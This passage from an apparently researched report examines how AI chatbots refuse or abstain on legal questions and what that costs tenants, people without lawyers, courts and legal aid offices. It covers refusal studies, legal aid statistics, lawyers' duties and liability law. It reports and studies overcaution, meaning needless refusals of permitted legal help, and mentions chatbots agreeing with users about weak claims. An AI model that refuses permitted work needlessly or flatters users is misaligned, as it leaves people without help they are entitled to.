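The rates varied widely by model. The GPT-5.4 configurations helped with 8 to 11 percent of the requests about indefensible rules, while Grok 4 helped with 58 percent. But Grok 4 also helped people evade a third of the sound rules, so it was more permissive without being much better at distinguishing sound rules from indefensible ones.

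Pattison and colleagues count a reply as a refusal whenever the user still can't do what they asked, even if the reply is sympathetic and directs them to a lawful remedy. Such a reply may be the better answer for a tenant, since evading a bad lease term could get her evicted and challenging it might not. The researchers also left out requests for lawful help, such as drafting a complaint, so their 75.4 percent figure can't be used to predict what would happen to the tenant in Jacksonville, who wants to use a defense the law gives her.

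### Local law, income and legal need

People whose cases depend on obscure local law may get more refusals than others, but this has not been established. There is less text about city housing codes and small courts' filing rules than about federal law, so a model has less to learn from. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study in which models correctly answered 79 percent of questions about everyday American culture and 12 percent of those about Ethiopian culture. It also cites evidence that models recall facts about lower-income countries less accurately. If models are also less accurate on local law, a well-calibrated system would abstain on it more often, and an overconfident one would give more wrong answers.

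AI systems may also refuse requests for advice more often than requests for information, because some providers restrict advice. *LLMs & Legal Aid* (2025) studied what people asked a language model in a legal aid setting. In more than 35 percent of the queries, people sought advice or an opinion, such as which procedure to choose or how likely they were to win. A chatbot that strictly applied the court clerks' rule would decline at least part of each of these queries.

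The closest test of refusals by income concerns complaints about banks and other financial companies. Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, had AI models rewrite each complaint in 36 styles meant to suggest the writer's age, location, education and social status while keeping the facts the same. Three AI systems then decided whether the person should get money, some other remedy or nothing. Across 1,000 complaints, styles that suggested more education or higher status got slightly more generous decisions, but the share receiving money never differed by more than half a percentage point between groups. Wording mattered more for individuals, since two versions of the same complaint got different decisions about money 2.6 to 6.3 percent of the time, depending on the system.

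Priest also tested a rule that refers the most uncertain 20 percent of cases elsewhere, which is close to abstention. The test detected no difference between the styles, though Priest warns that this does not show there is none.

Writing style is also a weak substitute for income. Poorer people may have different legal problems from richer people, and rewriting the same complaint in another style can't capture that difference. To find out whether an AI system refuses poorer people more often, researchers would need real legal questions from people whose incomes they know, along with correct answers, to count the false abstentions in each group. They would also need to record how urgent each problem was, because a needless refusal does more harm when the deadline is five days away.

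## What people do when they cannot get a legal answer

How much a refusal harms someone depends on where they go next. A lawyer opens a research database. Someone without a lawyer might call a legal aid office, ask a friend, try another chatbot or give up. In the United States, legal aid offices turn away about half of the eligible people who apply, and most people with a serious legal problem never apply.

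### Pricing the next-best option

Chow's rule can account for what people do after a refusal. Suppose a person who gets a refusal turns to a second source, such as a friend or another chatbot, whose answer is right with probability *q*. If acting on a wrong answer causes the same loss *L* regardless of who gave it, a refusal leads to an average loss of (1 − *q*) × *L*. Substituting this for *R* in the threshold 1 − *R*/*L* gives *q*. The system should therefore answer whenever it is more likely to be right than the source the person would use instead.

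Here *q* is the second source's accuracy on that particular question. Chatbots trained on similar text probably do poorly on similar questions, so a second chatbot's average accuracy would overstate *q* on the questions the first one declines.

The invented costs used earlier were $3,000 for a wrong answer, $1,500 for doing nothing and $300 for a lawyer. If legal aid solves the problem for free whenever it accepts someone, the thresholds are:

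| What the person does after a refusal | Cost of refusal | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Pays a lawyer | $300 | 0.90 |
| Applies to legal aid, which accepts 51% of applicants, and otherwise does nothing | $735 | 0.76 |
| Acts on a source that is right 70% of the time | $900 | 0.70 |
| Acts on a source that is right half the time | $1,500 | 0.50 |
| Does nothing | $1,500 | 0.50 |

### Who gets legal help

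The Legal Services Corporation, a nonprofit that Congress set up in 1974, is the largest single funder of civil legal aid for low-income Americans. According to its *LSC Requests $2 Billion to Provide Civil Legal Assistance to Low-Income Americans*, 3.7 million eligible people seek help each year from the offices it funds. Those offices don't have enough money to help everyone, so they turn away 49 percent, or about 1.8 million people.

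The Legal Services Corporation also runs a household survey, because that count leaves out people who never contact an office. For the Corporation's 2022 report, *The Justice Gap*, the research group NORC surveyed more than 5,000 adults, about 2,000 of them from households at or below 125 percent of the federal poverty line. Roughly three-quarters of the low-income households had faced at least one civil legal problem in the previous year. Of the problems that affected them substantially, they sought legal help for about a quarter, and they got no legal help or not enough for 92 percent.

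Most of that 92 percent therefore comes from people who never sought help, and nearly half of those who hadn't sought help for a problem gave cost as a reason. If people applied to legal aid for a quarter of their problems and did nothing about the rest, a refusal would cost them about $1,310 on average, using the table's figures, and the threshold would be 0.56. This is probably too pessimistic, because some people solve the problem themselves. But a chatbot that answers only "consult an attorney" recommends a step that people on low incomes usually don't take.

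Even an office that accepts someone may not take on the whole case. According to the Legal Services Corporation's *New LSC report shows rise in cases involving domestic violence*, the offices closed more than 771,000 cases in 2025 and gave legal education or information to nearly 1.4 million people. The Corporation uses its figures to ask Congress for more money, so it has a reason to stress the shortfall. The turn-away rate also doesn't show how long successful applicants wait, and if the office calls the tenant in Jacksonville back after her deadline, it has in effect turned her away.

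Paying a lawyer is hard for anyone poor enough to qualify for legal aid. The Legal Services Corporation's *LSC says $2 billion needed* gives the 2026 income limit as $19,950 for a person living alone, or about $384 a week before tax. At the example's fee of $300, one answer from a lawyer would take more than three-quarters of a week's income. A person who earns $21,000 is over the limit but would still spend nearly as large a share.

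The pattern is similar in other countries. The World Justice Project, a research organization, surveyed more than 100,000 people in 101 countries for *Global Insights on Access to Justice 2019*. About half had experienced a legal problem in the previous two years. Of those, 29 percent sought any advice, most often from family or friends, and 17 percent took the problem to a court or another third party. The survey covered people of all incomes and counted minor problems, so its percentages aren't directly comparable with the American ones. In both surveys, though, most people with a legal problem did not get professional advice, and for many of them *q* is the accuracy of what a relative tells them.

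### Court clerks and the tax helpline

Public institutions refused legal questions on a large scale long before chatbots existed. American courts traditionally told their clerks not to give legal advice. In his 1995 article *"No Legal Advice From Court Personnel": What Does That Mean?*, Greacen argued that it was unclear what counted as advice, and that staff trying to obey the rule withheld help they could properly have given.

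The state guidelines that followed kept the ban on advice but listed, often side by side, what staff may and may not do. The lists protect people seeking help as well as the court, because a clerk who knows what is allowed has less reason to refuse requests that only come close to legal advice. A developer that trains a model not to give "legal advice" without defining the term should expect the same overcaution, and could reduce it with similar lists.

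Starting with the 2014 filing season, the IRS answered only "basic" tax law questions by phone and at its walk-in offices, and only from January to mid-April. It also stopped preparing returns at those offices. The agency blamed budget cuts and directed people to its website, tax software and volunteer preparers.

As National Taxpayer Advocate, Nina Olson represented taxpayers inside the IRS. She objected that roughly 15 million people file later in the year and would have nobody at the agency to ask. She thought a government that writes such complicated tax laws should be able to answer questions about them.

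Both the clerks and the IRS were making what this report calls policy refusals. An IRS employee who knew the answer in April still knew it in May. The agency had a serious reason, since it had less money and other work to do, but its refusals left taxpayers to pay a preparer, search for the answer or guess. That excuse is weaker for a chatbot provider, because answering one more question costs it very little.

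It is hard to tell how much either policy harmed the public, because there is rarely a record of what people did after they left a counter or hung up. Some went on to sue, and researchers have begun to look for signs of AI use in the court records.

### More people are suing without a lawyer

*Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) covers more than 4.5 million federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. For two decades, about 11 percent of these cases involved a self-represented litigant, but the share rose to 14.5 percent in fiscal year 2024 and 16.8 percent in 2025. The number of cases with a self-represented litigant rose from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490, while the number with lawyers on both sides hardly changed.

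The increase was concentrated in areas such as civil rights and consumer credit, where much of the work is writing a clear account of the facts. There was almost no increase in patent and securities cases, which need long and specialized legal work. This is what we would expect if AI had made documents easier to write.

Almost all of the growth came from plaintiffs, the people who start lawsuits. The number of cases in which only the defendant lacked a lawyer fell from 4,650 a year to 3,896. The tenant in Jacksonville is a defendant, so these figures are little help in understanding people like her. The number of cases is the same whether a tenant uses AI to answer an eviction suit or gets a refusal and loses by default.

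Shah and Levy also looked for AI-written text in the documents themselves. They drew 200 federal complaints at random from each year between 2019 and 2026 and ran them through Pangram, a commercial detector. It flagged only 1 of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022, so it rarely mistakes older human writing for AI. The flagged share was 1 percent in 2023, 3.5 percent in 2024, 10.5 percent in 2025 and 18 percent in early 2026.

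That 18 percent covers all complaints, including those by lawyers, and comes from an archive with too few complaints from self-represented people. If those people use AI more than lawyers do, the true share is higher. With only 200 complaints a year, random variation also means the 2026 figure could be anywhere from about 13 to 24 percent.

In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) scored 12,842 complaints by self-represented plaintiffs, drawn from civil rights cases and a broad group of other statutory cases, on three features of AI prose: sentences of even length, words that AI uses unusually often, and a varied vocabulary. Some people wrote like that before ChatGPT, so Cohen-Sasson took the share of complaints that scored above a cutoff and subtracted the share of older complaints that did. The remaining increase was 13.9 percent of freely written complaints and 4.3 percent of those on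 standard court forms, or 9.8 percent overall. With stricter and looser cutoffs, the figure for freely written complaints ranged from 10.3 to 15.4 percent.

Neither method can detect someone who asks a chatbot about the law and then writes the complaint without AI. The figures therefore measure AI drafting, and the number of people who take legal advice from AI is probably larger.

State courts handle nearly all American cases, and AI drafting may be more common there. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* describes a study of complaints in four state courts, published in November 2026. In Santa Clara County, California, the share of examined complaints with signs of AI drafting rose from almost zero in 2022 to more than a third in 2026. According to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers*, the share was similar in San Francisco,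 and the figures exclude debt collection suits.

The Stanford team also showed how fragile such estimates are. One detector flagged from 10 to 98 percent of the same Santa Clara complaints, depending on its settings. The researchers calibrated their own method with filings that contained invented citations, because they could be confident those involved AI. They then measured whether new complaints looked more like those filings or like complaints from before ChatGPT. This is a sensible way to get known examples, but people who file invented citations are careless users of AI and may write differently from careful ones.

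AI may not explain the whole rise in lawsuits. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that Shah and Levy ignore other pressures, such as the decline in federal enforcement as lawyers left the Justice Department over the previous 18 months. When the government stops pursuing offenders, victims may have to sue them instead. The response also criticizes the study for relying on a proprietary detector and citing only one working paper to support the detector's accuracy.

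Shah and Levy point out that self-represented filings in all but six states exceeded their pre-AI peak. This rules out a local cause, but a retreat by the federal government would also affect every state. The timing fits AI better, since the share had already reached 14.5 percent in fiscal 2024, before those departures. The departures could still have contributed to the further rise in 2025. Shah and Levy do not claim to have shown that AI caused the increase.

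### Whether AI helps them win

So far, AI seems to have helped people get into court more than it has helped them win. Shah and Levy compared cases that ended within 180 days. Judges dismissed about 60 percent of self-represented cases before AI and 63 percent after, and the share that settled rose from about 20 to 23 percent. Self-represented litigants won outright in fewer than 1 percent of cases in both periods.

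Because the percentages held steady while the total grew, more people got something from their claims. The number of settlements rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900. It is unclear how many of those were good outcomes, because the data don't include the amounts, and defendants sometimes settle weak claims to avoid legal fees.

Cohen-Sasson compared free-form complaints with and without signs of AI, all from after ChatGPT's release:

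| | Signs of AI | No signs of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Legal citations per 1,000 words (median) | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| Plaintiff's first case in the sample | 79% | 70% |
| Court waived the filing fee | 27% | 24% |
| Case ended before the defendant answered | 48% | 39% |
| Case dismissed | 61% | 54% |
| Plaintiff won, among cases with a judgment for either side | 6% | 8% |

The complaints with signs of AI looked more professional but did worse. The gap in wins means little because there were only three wins in 47 judgments, but the gaps in dismissals and early endings are unlikely to be due to chance. Cohen-Sasson suggests that AI adds citations without improving the facts, which matter more at this stage. Easier drafting may also lead people to file weaker cases, and chatbots tend to agree with their users, which could persuade people that a poor claim is a good one.

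The comparison does not show that AI harmed these plaintiffs. Some of them might never have sued without it, and would then have recovered nothing. Many recent cases are still pending. The scoring method also puts some complaints from each group in the wrong column, which probably makes the differences look smaller than they are.

It is also unclear whether AI reaches the people with the fewest alternatives. Fee waivers, which courts give to plaintiffs who can't afford the filing fee, were about equally common in both groups. Among all self-represented plaintiffs, the share with a waiver fell from 42.3 to 35.9 percent after ChatGPT's release. The new plaintiffs may have too much money to qualify for legal aid and too little to hire a lawyer, but neither study measured incomes.

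Researchers would have to randomly assign AI help to find out whether it changes outcomes, as they have done with help from human lawyers. In a Massachusetts experiment that Shah and Levy cite, Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy (2013) offered some tenants facing eviction a lawyer for the whole case and others only limited help, such as assistance with forms. About two-thirds of the tenants in the first group kept their homes, compared with about one-third in the second. A companion experiment in a specialized housing court found no clear difference.

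A chatbot that explains the law and drafts papers resembles the limited help given in the first experiment, so that experiment suggests that even a good AI answer can be a poor substitute for a lawyer. Because both groups received some help, the experiment can't show how much better off a tenant is with limited help than with none, the comparison that matters most when an AI refuses to answer.

### Who pays for wrong answers

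*Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl et al., 2024) tested chatbots on questions about federal court cases and found that they gave false answers at least 58 percent of the time. The chatbots also often accepted mistaken assumptions in the questions. Dahl and colleagues warned that the risk was greatest for people representing themselves in court, who had the most to gain from the technology and few other legal resources. Those models are long out of date, but a person without a legal database still has trouble checking a citation.

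Self-represented people may also get worse answers than lawyers do from the same model. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that what they submit differs significantly from what a lawyer would, and that models are sensitive to poor input and framing. A lawyer knows which facts matter and leaves out the rest. If the argument is right, test scores based on well-framed legal questions overstate a chatbot's accuracy for people without a lawyer.

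Some of these errors harm other people. Demir's count of 2,203 court matters comes from Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a worldwide tracker. It had about 712 decisions in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By April it had more than 1,200, about 800 of them from US courts, according to OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026).

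The total of 2,203 matters is still incomplete because the tracker adds many cases late. It now lists 939 matters from before 2026, over 200 more than it held at the end of 2025. It also misses invented citations that no judge noticed. Lawyers are responsible for some of the matters, and a federal court ordered one lawyer in Oregon to pay $109,700.

Even so, 2,203 matters worldwide is small compared with the 41,490 self-represented cases that reached US federal courts in a single year. Ordinary paperwork may be the larger burden. Shah and Levy found that by the second quarter of 2025, the average self-represented case produced 23.3 docket entries (filings, orders and other events) in its first 180 days, up from 16.9. Combined with the extra cases, this raised the total number of entries per court by 158 percent. Cases did not take longer to finish, so the courts have coped so far, but they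 cannot add judgeships without Congress.

The number of entries per case also rose 23 percent in cases with lawyers. Lawyers use AI too, and Shah and Levy warn of an arms race in which both sides file more without settling more disputes.

When people represent themselves, their opponents have to respond to what they file. Strom (2026), in *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*, reports that an employer-side law firm found a 49 percent rise in self-represented employment suits in one year. One insurer, Nippon Life, has sued OpenAI over the cost of such filings. *The Surge of Pro Se Plaintiffs* (2026), based on experience at a Minneapolis defense firm, describes longer complaints and more motions that look professional but are legally unsound. It also acknowledges that many of these people represent themselves because they have no other choice. Some of what opponents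 pay is money they owe to people whom AI helped to claim it.

These outside costs are a reason to set a higher threshold, at least for some users. Suppose each wrong answer costs courts and opponents $2,000, in addition to the $3,000 it costs the user. The threshold then rises from 0.50 to 0.70 for a user who would otherwise do nothing, and from 0.90 to 0.94 for one who would otherwise pay a lawyer.

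However, the threshold stays at *q* for a person who would act on another source, because a wrong answer from that source burdens the court and the opponent just as much. Refusing someone who will file anyway protects the court only if the next source is more accurate. If a chatbot turns away a plaintiff who then gets a complaint from a less accurate one, the judge still has to read that complaint.

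## What a lawyer owes a person they turn away

American lawyers are also free to refuse almost anyone, and a tenant they turn away has the same five days to find help elsewhere. But a lawyer who tells a stranger that they have no case has given legal advice, and may have to pay for the harm if the advice was careless. In 1980, Minnesota's highest court upheld awards totaling $649,500 against a lawyer and his firm over one unpaid conversation of about 45 minutes.

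### When a lawyer may or must refuse

The American Bar Association (ABA), the main national association of US lawyers, publishes model rules of professional conduct, which each state adapts. Apart from court appointments, no rule requires a lawyer to take a particular client. According to the preamble in *Excerpts from the ABA Model Rules of Professional Conduct for Lawyers*, most of a lawyer's duties begin only after a person has asked for legal services and the lawyer has agreed to provide them.

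Rule 1.1 requires competence, so a lawyer must not take on work they can't do properly. But the official comments let a lawyer accept a case in a new field if they can learn it through study or bring in a lawyer who already knows it. In an emergency, a lawyer without the usual skill may give whatever help is reasonably necessary if referring the person or consulting a colleague is impractical. Chow's rule treats the system's confidence as fixed, but an unsure lawyer can often become more certain before deciding whether to help, and so can a chatbot if it can search a legal database or ask which state the user lives in.

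Rule 1.16 lists the cases a lawyer has to refuse, such as those that would break another rule or help a client commit a crime. Since a 2023 revision, it has also required lawyers to look into the facts before accepting a client. *Old Is New Again*, a guide from the lawyers' insurer CNA, points out that other rules already implied such an inquiry. A lawyer who withdraws from a case must take reasonable steps to protect the client, such as giving notice, leaving time to find another lawyer and handing over papers, but doesn't owe these protections to people they never accepted as clients.

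Rule 1.18 partly protects *prospective clients*, people who consult a lawyer about possibly hiring them. The ABA adopted it in 2002, according to Washington State Bar News' *RPC 1.18* (2025). The lawyer must keep what they learn confidential and may be unable to represent the other side. DRI, an association of defense lawyers, warns that even a short consultation can disqualify the lawyer's whole firm from a later case. The rule doesn't require lawyers to warn about deadlines. But if a lawyer helps a prospective client with the merits of a case, a comment to the rule refers the lawyer to the competence rule, so a lawyer who turns someone down but gives an opinion on their case must form that opinion competently.

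A lawyer who doesn't take a whole case can also offer limited help, such as one phone consultation about a common problem. Rule 1.2(c) allows this if the limit is reasonable and the client gives informed consent. The advice must still be competent, but under comment language that the State Bar of Wisconsin reproduces, the limit affects how much preparation is enough. Rule 6.5 relaxes the checks for conflicts of interest for short consultations at clinics and hotlines sponsored by courts and nonprofits. If brief help would not be reasonable in the circumstances, the clinic's lawyer may still give advice but must tell the person that they need more help.

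Under Rule 6.1, lawyers should aim to do at least 50 hours of free legal work a year, but nobody can discipline them for doing none. The United States has about 1.3 million lawyers. If they all met the target and spent those hours on the 1.8 million people legal aid offices turn away each year, each person would get about 36 hours. The profession accepts a responsibility to people who can't pay, but the tenant in Jacksonville can't hold any particular lawyer to it.

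### The Togstad case

In August 1971, John Togstad went into a Minnesota hospital with severe headaches caused by an aneurysm, a bulge in the wall of an artery in his neck and head. A surgeon, Paul Blake, put an adjustable clamp on an artery in Togstad's neck to close it gradually and relieve the pressure. The main risk was that too little blood would reach the brain. Two days later, with the clamp half closed, a nurse found that Togstad could not speak or move. A resident doctor left the clamp as it was, and Blake opened it when he arrived about an hour later. Togstad remained unable to speak and severely paralyzed in his right arm and leg.

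His wife, Joan, became suspicious because the nurses were upset and one of them told her she had found him only after entering the room by mistake. About 14 months after he went into the hospital, his former supervisor took Joan to see a lawyer, Jerre Miller. The Minnesota Supreme Court's *Togstad v. Vesely, Otto, Miller & Keefe* (1980) records two versions of that meeting.

By her account, Miller took notes, asked questions and told her he did not think they had a case but would discuss it with his partner. She understood that he would call if he changed his mind. He didn't call, and after a few days she concluded there was no case. She denied that he told her his firm lacked expertise in medical malpractice, that she should see another lawyer, or that she had only two years to sue.

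Miller testified that he told her only that nothing she described suggested a case his firm would want to take. He said he told her that this was just his opinion, that the firm were not experts, and that she should get any second opinion promptly. He had also promised to consult a specialist, Charles Hvass, and to call her if Hvass disagreed. Miller recalled that Hvass saw no liability, so he never called her. Hvass, who later testified as an expert for Miller and his firm, did not remember the conversation.

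When Joan Togstad met Miller, she had roughly ten months left to sue. She next consulted a lawyer a year later, after the time limit had passed. The Togstads then sued Miller and his firm. The jury found that Blake's negligence had caused the paralysis, that Miller had given negligent advice, and that the Togstads would otherwise have won their case against Blake. It awarded $610,500 to John and $39,000 to Joan.

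The Minnesota Supreme Court required the Togstads to prove that a lawyer–client relationship existed, that Miller was negligent, that his negligence caused them a loss, and that they would have won their case against the surgeon. Miller and Joan Togstad had not discussed fees, and he never billed her. The court still found a relationship under both contract and negligence law, because she had sought and received legal advice and Miller could have foreseen that careless advice would harm her.

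Other lawyers provided the evidence of negligence. John McNulty, who practiced in Minneapolis, testified that a lawyer who declines a case only has to tell the person so, but a lawyer who gives an opinion on the merits of a medical claim must first check the hospital records and consult an expert. Hvass testified that a lawyer asked for such an opinion 14 months after the injury should also mention the two-year limit. The court held that the jury could find Miller negligent both for skipping the research and for not mentioning the deadline.

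The law firm then tried to make the surgeon pay part of the award. Justice Peterson, writing for the same court in 1981, held that a lawyer in this position could not recover anything from the surgeon. The surgeon's negligence had caused the injury, but the lawyer had to pay for it because of the careless legal opinion.

### Letters that decline a case

Many lawyers now send a *non-engagement letter* to people they turn away. In it, the firm usually explains that it is not taking the case and has not judged its merits, that deadlines may apply, and that the person should see another lawyer promptly. Aaron Hall, a Minnesota lawyer who publishes a template called a "Togstad letter", writes that the duty to communicate critical deadlines "does not evaporate simply because no retainer was signed".

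The letter also prevents misunderstandings like that of Joan Togstad, who took Miller's silence to mean she had no case. *Creating an Attorney-Client Relationship*, a chapter for lawyers, explains that a person who knows little law believes the lawyer has given them accurate and complete information, and may assume this includes any time limit they need to know about. The tenant could make the same mistake with a chatbot that explains her defense but not the rent deposit.

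A letter can protect the lawyer without helping the recipient much. Working out the exact deadline is legal work the lawyer has just declined, and a wrong date could cause the loss the letter is meant to prevent. Lawyers therefore have a reason to write only that time limits may be short. That warning would be of some use to Joan Togstad, who had ten months left, but the tenant needs to know that the deadline is Monday.

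English courts also ask what the lawyer took on. In *Minkin v Landsberg* (2015), a woman had agreed a divorce settlement, but the court would not approve the paperwork. She hired a solicitor to redraft it, came to regret the deal and sued the solicitor for failing to warn her against it. The Court of Appeal ruled for the solicitor, who had agreed only to redraft the paperwork.

Lord Justice Jackson wrote that solicitors must also give advice that is reasonably incidental to the agreed work, and that how much depends partly on the client. An inexperienced client expects to be warned about risks that the solicitor can see and the client can't, while an experienced businessman doesn't want to pay to hear what he already knows. Lady Justice King was concerned that a broader duty could make solicitors who accept a small drafting job responsible for the whole settlement. They might then stop accepting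 such jobs, and people who could afford only limited help would get none.

### How far the comparison with a chatbot goes

McNulty's distinction applies naturally to chatbots. "I can't help with legal questions" is like a lawyer declining a case, while "Your landlord's notice is valid, so you have no defense" is like Miller's opinion. By the lawyers' standard, refusing is safe, but giving an opinion requires research. A lawyer who explained the tenant's defense but left out the deposit might also be negligent, even if everything they told her was true.

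An abstention can also sound like an opinion. Suppose a chatbot tells the tenant, "I'm not confident that this notice gives you a defense." This may mean that the chatbot can't tell whether she has one, but she could easily take it to mean that she will probably lose. A non-engagement letter avoids this by making clear that the lawyer has not judged the merits, and a chatbot could do the same in one sentence.

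The best argument for expecting something like a lawyer's care from a chatbot is that the Togstad decision depended on reliance. Joan Togstad had not paid or signed anything, but she asked for legal advice, received it and acted on it, and Miller could have foreseen that she would. Chatbot users also ask for legal advice, receive it and act on it, and providers know this. The point in *Creating an Attorney-Client Relationship* about people who mistake a partial answer for a complete one applies at least as well to a fluent written reply as to a conversation in an office.

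But a chatbot has no license and cannot agree to represent anyone, and the ABA's preamble ties most duties to that agreement. Users who have read a disclaimer also have less reason to rely on a chatbot than Joan Togstad had to rely on a lawyer she visited in his office. King's concern applies here too, because a provider that faced a lawyer's duties whenever it discussed a case might refuse to discuss any. Most US states do not require lawyers to carry malpractice insurance, so a chatbot's lack of it matters less than it may seem. Whether a court would make a provider pay is a separate question of general liability law.

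In *(A)I Am Not a Lawyer, But...*, Cheong, Xia and colleagues (2024) asked 20 legal experts how a chatbot should respond to realistic legal questions. The experts raised concerns about unauthorized practice, confidentiality and liability for inaccurate advice. They mostly favored replies that give relevant information and help users work out the right questions to ask, without a definite judgment on the case. Court clerks are allowed to give similar help. Such replies would spare the tenant a careless opinion, but she would still need someone to apply the law to her notice.

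The comparison between lawyers and chatbots is weakest on the freedom to refuse. Lawyers need that freedom because a case takes up time they could spend on others, and because they can't represent both sides. A chatbot can answer both the landlord and the tenant at almost no cost. Someone refused by one lawyer can also try another, who may know the field better or have more time, but when a chatbot with millions of users refuses a kind of question, it refuses it for all of them. The rules for lawyers are a reasonable guide to how a chatbot should refuse, but they do little to justify a provider refusing as freely as lawyers do.

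If the chatbot belongs to a law firm, the lawyers' rules apply directly. Under the comment that DRI quotes, a consultation has probably occurred if a lawyer invites people to submit information about a case without clear warnings that limit the lawyer's obligations. A firm whose website chatbot collects the tenant's story without such warnings may owe her the duties of Rule 1.18. In Opinion 24-1 (January 2024), the Florida Bar warned lawyers about "overly welcoming" chatbots that might give legal advice or fail to identify themselves.

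The Florida Bar is considering another opinion, this one on AI agents (Robert, 2026, *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines*). The draft recommends telling clients when they are communicating with an AI program, and would keep AI agents away from work that calls for a lawyer's own judgment, such as negotiating claims. Deciding whether a caller has a case seems to be that kind of work. A review committee votes on the draft in December 2026, and final approval would probably not come before spring.

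### When a lawyer's research tool abstains

A lawyer who has taken a case can't leave the client's question unanswered because an AI tool abstained. The duty of competence still applies, so the lawyer has to find the answer another way or bring in someone who can.

A lawyer also has work to do when the tool gives an answer. In Formal Opinion 512 (July 2024), the ABA's ethics committee advised that the amount of checking depends on the tool and the task, and that a lawyer can't leave professional judgment to the software. State authorities have since become more specific. In *The New York State Unified Court System Has Adopted a New Rule* (2026), the court system announced a rule that lets lawyers use AI to prepare court papers without disclosing it, but requires them to review the papers carefully. *California Bar Proposes Rule Requiring Lawyers to Verify Every AI Output* (2026), from the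 California Courts Newsroom, describes a plan to write AI obligations into that state's competence rule.

Under Opinion 512, lawyers who bill by the hour may bill only for the time they actually spend. A lawyer who takes 15 minutes to enter information into an AI tool may charge for those 15 minutes and for reviewing the draft, but not for the hours the tool saved. Lawyers generally may not charge for learning to use a tool they will use regularly, unless the client asked for that particular tool. The committee also advised that a flat fee may become unreasonable if AI makes the work much faster and the fee stays the same.

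New York's lawyers now have similar advice. On October 31, 2026, the New York State Bar Association's governing body approved its 96-page *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which has separate guidelines on checking AI-assisted work, on fees and on AI systems open to the public. One of its aims is to keep legal decisions "in human hands", according to *Guidelines on artificial intelligence issued for lawyers* (Katz, 2026).

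Law360's *NY State Bar Says Attys Can't Bill Time Saved By AI* reports that lawyers should not bill for time saved by AI or for time spent learning a new tool. They may bill for checking the output, according to the headline of Captain Compliance's *New York Bar Tells Lawyers* (2026). The same article says the bar's guidelines do not amend New York's binding rules of conduct but show how bar leaders expect lawyers to apply those rules.

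The same principle implies that the client usually pays when the tool abstains, because the lawyer's search afterward is real work on the client's matter. An exception could apply if the lawyer caused the abstention. If the tool declined because the lawyer forgot to name the state, the extra hours come from inexperience with the tool, and billing the client for them would be hard to justify.

How the fee is set then determines who bears the cost. Suppose a lawyer's time costs $300 an hour and a research question takes five hours by hand. With an AI tool, it takes 15 minutes to enter the question and an hour to check the answer, which comes to $375. If the tool abstains, the lawyer has spent the 15 minutes and still needs the five hours, for a total of $1,575. The tool abstains on one question in four. These figures are invented:

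| Fee arrangement | Tool answers | Tool abstains | Who bears the extra $1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly | Client pays $375 | Client pays $1,575 | That client |
| Flat fee of $675 | Firm gains $300 | Firm loses $900 | All the firm's clients, through the fee |
| Share of the winnings | Firm spends $375 of time | Firm spends $1,575 of time | The firm |
| Free legal aid | 1.25 hours of staff time | 5.25 hours of staff time | People waiting for help |

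The $675 flat fee is the average cost per question, so it works like the break-even price for tax returns. Clients whose questions the tool can answer pay extra to cover those whose questions it can't. A regulator who looked only at an answered question, which cost $375, might find the fee excessive. But if firms had to charge everyone $375, they would lose $1,200 on every abstention and have a reason to turn away clients with unusual problems.

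Firms that bill by the hour have the weakest incentive to choose a tool that rarely abstains unnecessarily. Each false abstention adds $1,200 to the client's bill and nothing to the firm's costs, although a client who notices may take their work elsewhere. A firm that charges flat fees or a share of the winnings loses the $1,200 itself. LLRX's *Artificial Intelligence, ABA Formal Opinion 512 And Access To Justice* welcomes the ABA's acceptance of AI but argues that the opinion "misfires on the issue of attorney fees". One weakness of the opinion's approach is that a firm billing by the hour earns less when its tools improve, unless it can find more work to fill the time.

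In California, a general AI subscription is usually overhead, which the firm covers itself, according to Wilson Elser's *California State Bar Issues 2026 Ethics Guidance on AI Use*. Lawyers may pass on a charge for AI use on a particular matter if the fee agreement discloses it, but they can't mark it up without the client's informed written consent. If a tool charges per query, a client could therefore pay for a query the tool abstained on, and then for the lawyer's search.

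Legal aid offices can't bill anyone for the extra time. In the example, each abstention takes four more hours of a staff lawyer's time, enough to handle three other people's questions with the tool's help. An office that already turns away half of its eligible applicants would have to turn away more. The tenant could therefore lose her appointment because the office's research software abstained needlessly, even if she never uses a chatbot herself.

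## How liability law treats AI providers that answer and those that refuse

When research software abstains needlessly and a legal aid office loses four hours of a lawyer's time, the seller usually owes the office nothing unless its contract promised otherwise. A chatbot company that turns a tenant away usually owes her nothing either. But if its chatbot gives her a wrong answer, she may have a claim against the company, and so may the people she uses that answer against. A provider that worried only about lawsuits would therefore refuse more often than its users would like. Lawyers and industry groups have predicted that providers will do this, but there is little sign of it so far.

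### Harmful answers and failures to help

*Tort law* decides when someone must pay for harm they caused outside a contract. It treats causing harm and failing to prevent it very differently. In most US states, a person who watches a stranger drown and doesn't bother to throw a rope is not liable, but a person who carelessly steers a boat into the swimmer is. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of American case law that courts often follow, recognizes some exceptions in which a failure to help can lead to liability:

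- The two people have a special relationship, like that of an innkeeper and a guest. A free chatbot and its user would be a new addition to this group.
- The person who failed to help had created the danger. This might apply if a chatbot told the tenant she had a month to respond and then refused to discuss deadlines.
- The person started to help and did it carelessly, and the other person relied on that help. This might apply if a chatbot offered to prepare her court papers by Monday and refused on Monday afternoon.
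- The person stopped someone else from helping.

A bare refusal on the first evening fits none of these. The tenant has lost a few minutes but is otherwise no worse off than before she asked. An answer that explains her defense but omits the rent deposit is different, because the provider has given her information, and a half-truth can mislead.

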